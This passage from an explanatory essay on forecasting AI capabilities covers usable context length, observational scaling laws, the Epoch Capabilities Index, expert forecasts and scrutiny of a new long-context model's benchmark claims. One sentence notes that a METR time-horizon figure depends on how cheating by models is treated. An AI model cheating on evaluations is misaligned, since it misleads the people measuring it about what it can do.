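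3. Hold back the latest results and forecast them in three ways: from the headline trend, from the usable trend, and by assuming no change.
4. Widen the range if the series is short.
5. Check for ceilings and changes of method.
6. Write down what result would prove the forecast wrong.

### An example: searching long chat histories

A company might ask in February 2026 how long a chat history AI will be able to search by September. These histories contain many near-identical requests, so eight-needle MRCR is a reasonable test. The company sets a pass mark of 80% and tracks the longest tested input at which any model reaches it. It has to set the mark before it starts tracking, because models reached 75% at a million tokens about half a year before they reached 80%.

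| Model | Release | Context window | Longest tested input with at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million | 256,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (held back) | September 2026 | 1.05 million | about 1 million |

Usable length rose 32-fold in the eight months between the first two models, while the context window stayed the same. The headline trend depends on which models the company tracks. A trend based on these two alone would forecast no growth, while Epoch AI's fit to many models shows context windows growing 30-fold a year. The company could assume that usable length will grow at the same rate.

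| Forecast for September 2026 | Without a ceiling | Capped at the window |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Usable trend | 5 million | 1 million |
| Headline trend, 30-fold a year | 1.8 million | 1 million |
| Result | about 1 million | about 1 million |

Extrapolating the usable trend without a ceiling gives a forecast that is too high by a factor of five, and assuming no change gives one that is too low by a factor of four, so neither is clearly better. The headline window trend comes closest, but only because two errors partly cancel. Extrapolating it means assuming that windows will grow and that the usable share will stay the same, but windows did not grow, and the share that the best model could use rose about fourfold. A company that checked only the final number would have missed both errors and concluded that the window trend works.

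Two measurements can't support a precise forecast. If noise is as large relative to growth as it was in the fastest-improving older technologies, the error formula puts the one-standard-deviation range at a factor of about 70 in either direction, or from roughly 70,000 to 350 million tokens. But a model can't use more text in one request than its context window holds, and by February 2026 the leading companies had shown little interest in going beyond a million tokens. Capping the range at that size leaves a forecast of roughly 70,000 to a million tokens.

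A series of record scores also leaves out setbacks, such as Claude Opus 4.7's drop to 59.2% at 256,000 tokens. The record didn't change, but a customer who upgraded from Opus 4.6 would have moved to a model below the pass mark. Anyone who depends on one supplier should track that supplier's current model as well as the record, and note the reasoning setting and harness beside each score.

For the last step, the company could write: "Before 1 September 2027, a model on public sale will score at least 80% on eight-needle MRCR at two million tokens." It should add a probability and name the version of the test. A model that accepts ten million tokens but scores 70% would not satisfy this forecast, nor would longer usable length within existing context windows. The company should also decide who will run the test, since sellers stop reporting benchmarks when it suits them.

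### Predicting a task from general ability

Many tasks have no usable series, or one with only two or three points. A forecaster can then use results from other tests, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) turns this idea into a forecasting method. An ordinary *scaling law* relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, and researchers usually fit it to several sizes of one model. An *observational* scaling law uses public models from many developers. The method assumes that a few underlying abilities determine all of a model's scores, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities.

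To estimate the abilities, Ruan and colleagues took 77 models' scores on eight common benchmarks and looked for the weighted averages that captured most of the differences between models. One average, which they call general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%. They then fitted the score p on a new task to the three abilities S₁, S₂ and S₃:

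ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The left side is the logit, so the formula describes an S-curve. If the formula uses a single ability, and models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 score 5%, 12% and 27% on a firm's contract questions, the logit rises by about one per unit of ability. A model with an ability of 4 should then score about 50%, and one with an ability of 5 about 73%.

Within each model family, every ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the abilities were much more useful than compute for forecasting. In their standard test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that models seemed to acquire them suddenly at a certain size. With enough models plotted, the jumps were steep S-curves, and scores barely above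 chance often indicated where the rise would come.

One study predicted how well models would do as agents, which is closer to usable capability. It left out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks and accurately predicted their scores from the rest. But the models left out were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

Researchers can make a method like this look good by adjusting it until it predicts the held-back scores. Ruan and colleagues made some choices along the way, such as lowering the cutoff for two arithmetic tasks because the usual one made the prediction too easy. To guard against overfitting their method to the held-back scores, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions for the emergent tasks held up. Pimpale and colleagues'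 later comparison also favored a combined ability score.

The formula predicts a model's score from its ability, so a forecast of next year's scores also needs a forecast of ability. The scores it predicted were also from benchmarks, but a company can use its own work as the target if it has tested enough models on it. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from twelve well-chosen models as from all 47, so the testing need not be very expensive.

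### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) supplies the missing dates by putting models from several years on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

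A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method doesn't use release dates, so any steady rise it finds over time was not assumed.

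Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes its arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives most other models a 90% interval. It also compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate of general progress, going from 20% to 80% takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

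Epoch AI's dated scores allow a hindcast. The best score in June 2026 was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Here are forecasts of it from four earlier stretches of data, each using only the first and last record:

| Data used | Growth per year | Forecast for June 2026 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 136 | 130 |
| September to December 2024 | 22.9 | 177 | 143 |
| March 2023 to August 2025 | 9.9 | 158 | 150 |
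| September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.8 | 162 | 150 |

All four beat "no change", but the first two are poor. The first ends just before reasoning models arrived, and the second covers only three months, during which OpenAI released three reasoning models. The last is almost exact because it starts after the change of method and covers nearly a year. A forecaster in August 2025 would have had good reason to start there, though some of the accuracy is luck. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, so the forecaster would have seen slightly different numbers.

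Ho and colleagues ran a similar hindcast from September 2024, which also came out slightly too low. Their real forecast, made around October 2025, has done well so far. They expected capability to grow by 0.55 of their original units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They forecast 4.4 units for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. On the current scale, their growth rate puts the frontier at about 161 in June 2026, with a range of 159 to 163.

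To make the units meaningful, they related capability to METR's time horizons. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. Using SWE-bench Verified for this purpose was worse than using no benchmark. By this conversion, 4.4 units corresponds to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is sensitive to small errors in capability because each additional 0.2 units doubles the horizon.

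Later models give a rough check. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a five-point increase went with about a doubling of the horizon. GPT-5, at 150, had a horizon of 3.6 hours, so by that rule GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161, should have a horizon of about 16 hours. METR's usual scoring put it at 11 hours, which is reasonably close, although that figure depends heavily on how METR treats cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same index score as GPT-5 but a horizon about one and a half times as long.

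Such differences are to be expected when a single number summarizes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test with images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score, and that training for benchmarks can make a model's score too high.

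The index helps forecasters spot changes in method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. But when Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time. A forecaster who sees the index rise faster should look for a cause, such as a new way of training, before switching to the faster rate.

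None of this measures useful work directly. A forecaster can use the index to estimate how fast models are improving in general, but needs tests of the task itself to estimate how well models perform it.

### When to ask experts

A forecaster could ask experts instead of building a model. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both approaches on six energy technologies for which experts had given cost forecasts. They generated forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law using data up to various past years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

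The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030, which is worrying because their earlier ranges had missed more often.

Six technologies from one sector provide few independent tests. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports a co-author's caution that the technologies are correlated and that the study covers a particular period. Experts can also do better than this. For example, the people surveyed about AI benchmarks for the end of 2025 gave intervals of about the right width.

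Experts may be more useful when asked about the characteristics of a technology. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customization it needed, then used data on older technologies to turn the answers into rates of cost reduction. The resulting ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs for solar and wind power. AI forecasters might similarly ask engineers whether a task has a quick automatic check or depends on unwritten rules, then look at how fast models improved on similar tasks. Nobody seems to have validated such a method for AI, so it is best used to choose between trends.

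Choosing a trend model also takes judgment. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, finds that equally defensible models give materially different forecasts even with the same assumed learning rate. It is therefore safer to run several models and report the spread of their forecasts than to pick one, provided the forecaster chooses the models before seeing the results.

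### A new model with a four-million-token window

On 2 December 2026, the startup Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a reasoning model that accepts four million tokens. The company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports strong results on three long-context tests. Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* distinguishes the nominal window, the number of tokens a model accepts, from the functional window, its term for something close to effective context length. Whether the three scores establish a functional window of four million tokens depends on how long the test inputs were.

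| Test | Savant's score | Input length in tokens | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 92.6% | 4 million | all of it |
| AA-LCR | 84.5% | about 100,000 on average | 2.5% |
| LongBench v2 | 68% | median about 72,000, longest about 2.7 million | 1.8% at the median |

The AA-LCR length comes from Artificial Analysis (2025), which designed the test. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) gives lengths in words, converted here to tokens at 75 words per 100 tokens.

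Only the RULER score comes from inputs of four million tokens. It is well above RULER's pass mark of 85.6%, so by that rule Savant can use its whole window. This would be a remarkable result if others can repeat it, but RULER's tasks are artificial. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, describes Subquadratic's previous model and gives 128,000 tokens as RULER's longest standard length, so Savant's test was about 31 times as long. The rival models in the company's table accept only a million tokens and have no score to compare.

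The average could also hide a serious weakness. With an average of 92.6% across 13 tasks, Savant could have lost about seven points on every task, or scored 100% on eleven and about 52% on the other two. The second pattern is plausible because Ramirez and colleagues found that the previous model's remaining errors were concentrated in the word-counting tasks. A user searching for a clause would hardly notice such a weakness, but one adding up every payment in a company's records would.

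LongBench v2 is less relevant than Subquadratic's label for it, "8k-2M context range", suggests. Only 108 of its 503 questions come with more than 128,000 words, or about 171,000 tokens, and even the longest input would have left a third of the context window empty. Savant's score of 68% means about 342 correct answers. Guessing on the 108 long questions, which have four options each, would have got about 27 of them right, so Savant could have reached 68% by guessing on those and answering 80% of the shorter questions correctly. It probably did better than guess on the long ones, but the overall score can't show that.

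AA-LCR may matter most to buyers today, although it does not test performance at four million tokens. In Dotson's SiliconANGLE report on the launch (2026), the company's chief executive says that customers typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when a model accepts a million. Savant is competitive at the lower end of that range, scoring 84.5% on AA-LCR against 84.2% for GPT-6 Luna and 82.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test has only about 100 questions, so these gaps are too small to rank the models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* lists a top score of 88.7%, for Kimi K3.

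High AA-LCR scores may not carry over fully to new documents. The top score is 82.8% on the 100 public questions in Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)*, but 74.4% in Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended*, which adds 89 questions. The added questions may be harder, or models may have seen the public ones in training.

A buyer could reasonably conclude that Savant is worth trying for work with around 100,000 tokens, especially at its price. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* lists $0.10 per million input tokens, half of Luna's price and a twentieth of Sonnet's, so filling the window costs 40 cents. The RULER score justifies a trial for finding specific facts in much longer inputs, but not paying for Savant to analyze four million tokens of financial filings, a use the company advertises. On Fin-RATE, a test of financial work, Savant scored 52.2% and Sonnet 64.8%, although Sonnet's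 window is only a quarter the size.

A forecaster should enter four million tokens in the window series and 92.6% in a RULER series, and leave the entry for reasoning at four million tokens blank. Entering 84.5% there would assume the link between window and capability that the forecaster is trying to test. One reason for caution is that Ramirez and colleagues found, while training the previous model, that gains in retrieval "did not reliably transfer to other capabilities". Savant's window is also smaller than two earlier ones, Llama 4 Scout's ten million tokens and the twelve million that Subquadratic offered in May.

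Savant weakens the argument that cost will keep context windows near a million tokens. Filling the 140-million-token window predicted for November 2026 from Epoch AI's trend would cost $14 at Savant's price, compared with $2,240 at GPT-6.2 Astra's. This comparison assumes that Savant's price covers Subquadratic's costs, but a new company might sell at a loss.

The missing evidence would be cheap to collect. The test should follow Chroma's approach of keeping the task fixed and changing only the input length. A tester could write 400 questions that each require facts from several company documents, then add similar documents until the input reaches 100,000, 500,000, one million, two million and four million tokens. Some of the added documents should nearly match the question without answering it, but none should contradict the answer. The tester should also vary where the relevant documents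 appear. At Savant's price, the input for all five lengths would cost about $300.

With a pass mark of 80%, 400 questions give a margin of error of about four points either way. A score of 84% or more at four million tokens would show that Savant can reason over its full window on this task. A score of 76% or less would show that it can't, and the scores on shorter inputs would show roughly the length at which it starts to fail. A score in between would mean the test needs more questions. Someone other than Subquadratic should run the test, as the data company Appen did when it verified results for Subquadratic's previous model.

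The tester should also put the same four million tokens in files and have a model with a smaller window search them. If that model answers as many questions correctly at the same cost, the larger window has no practical advantage for this work, even if Savant passes.
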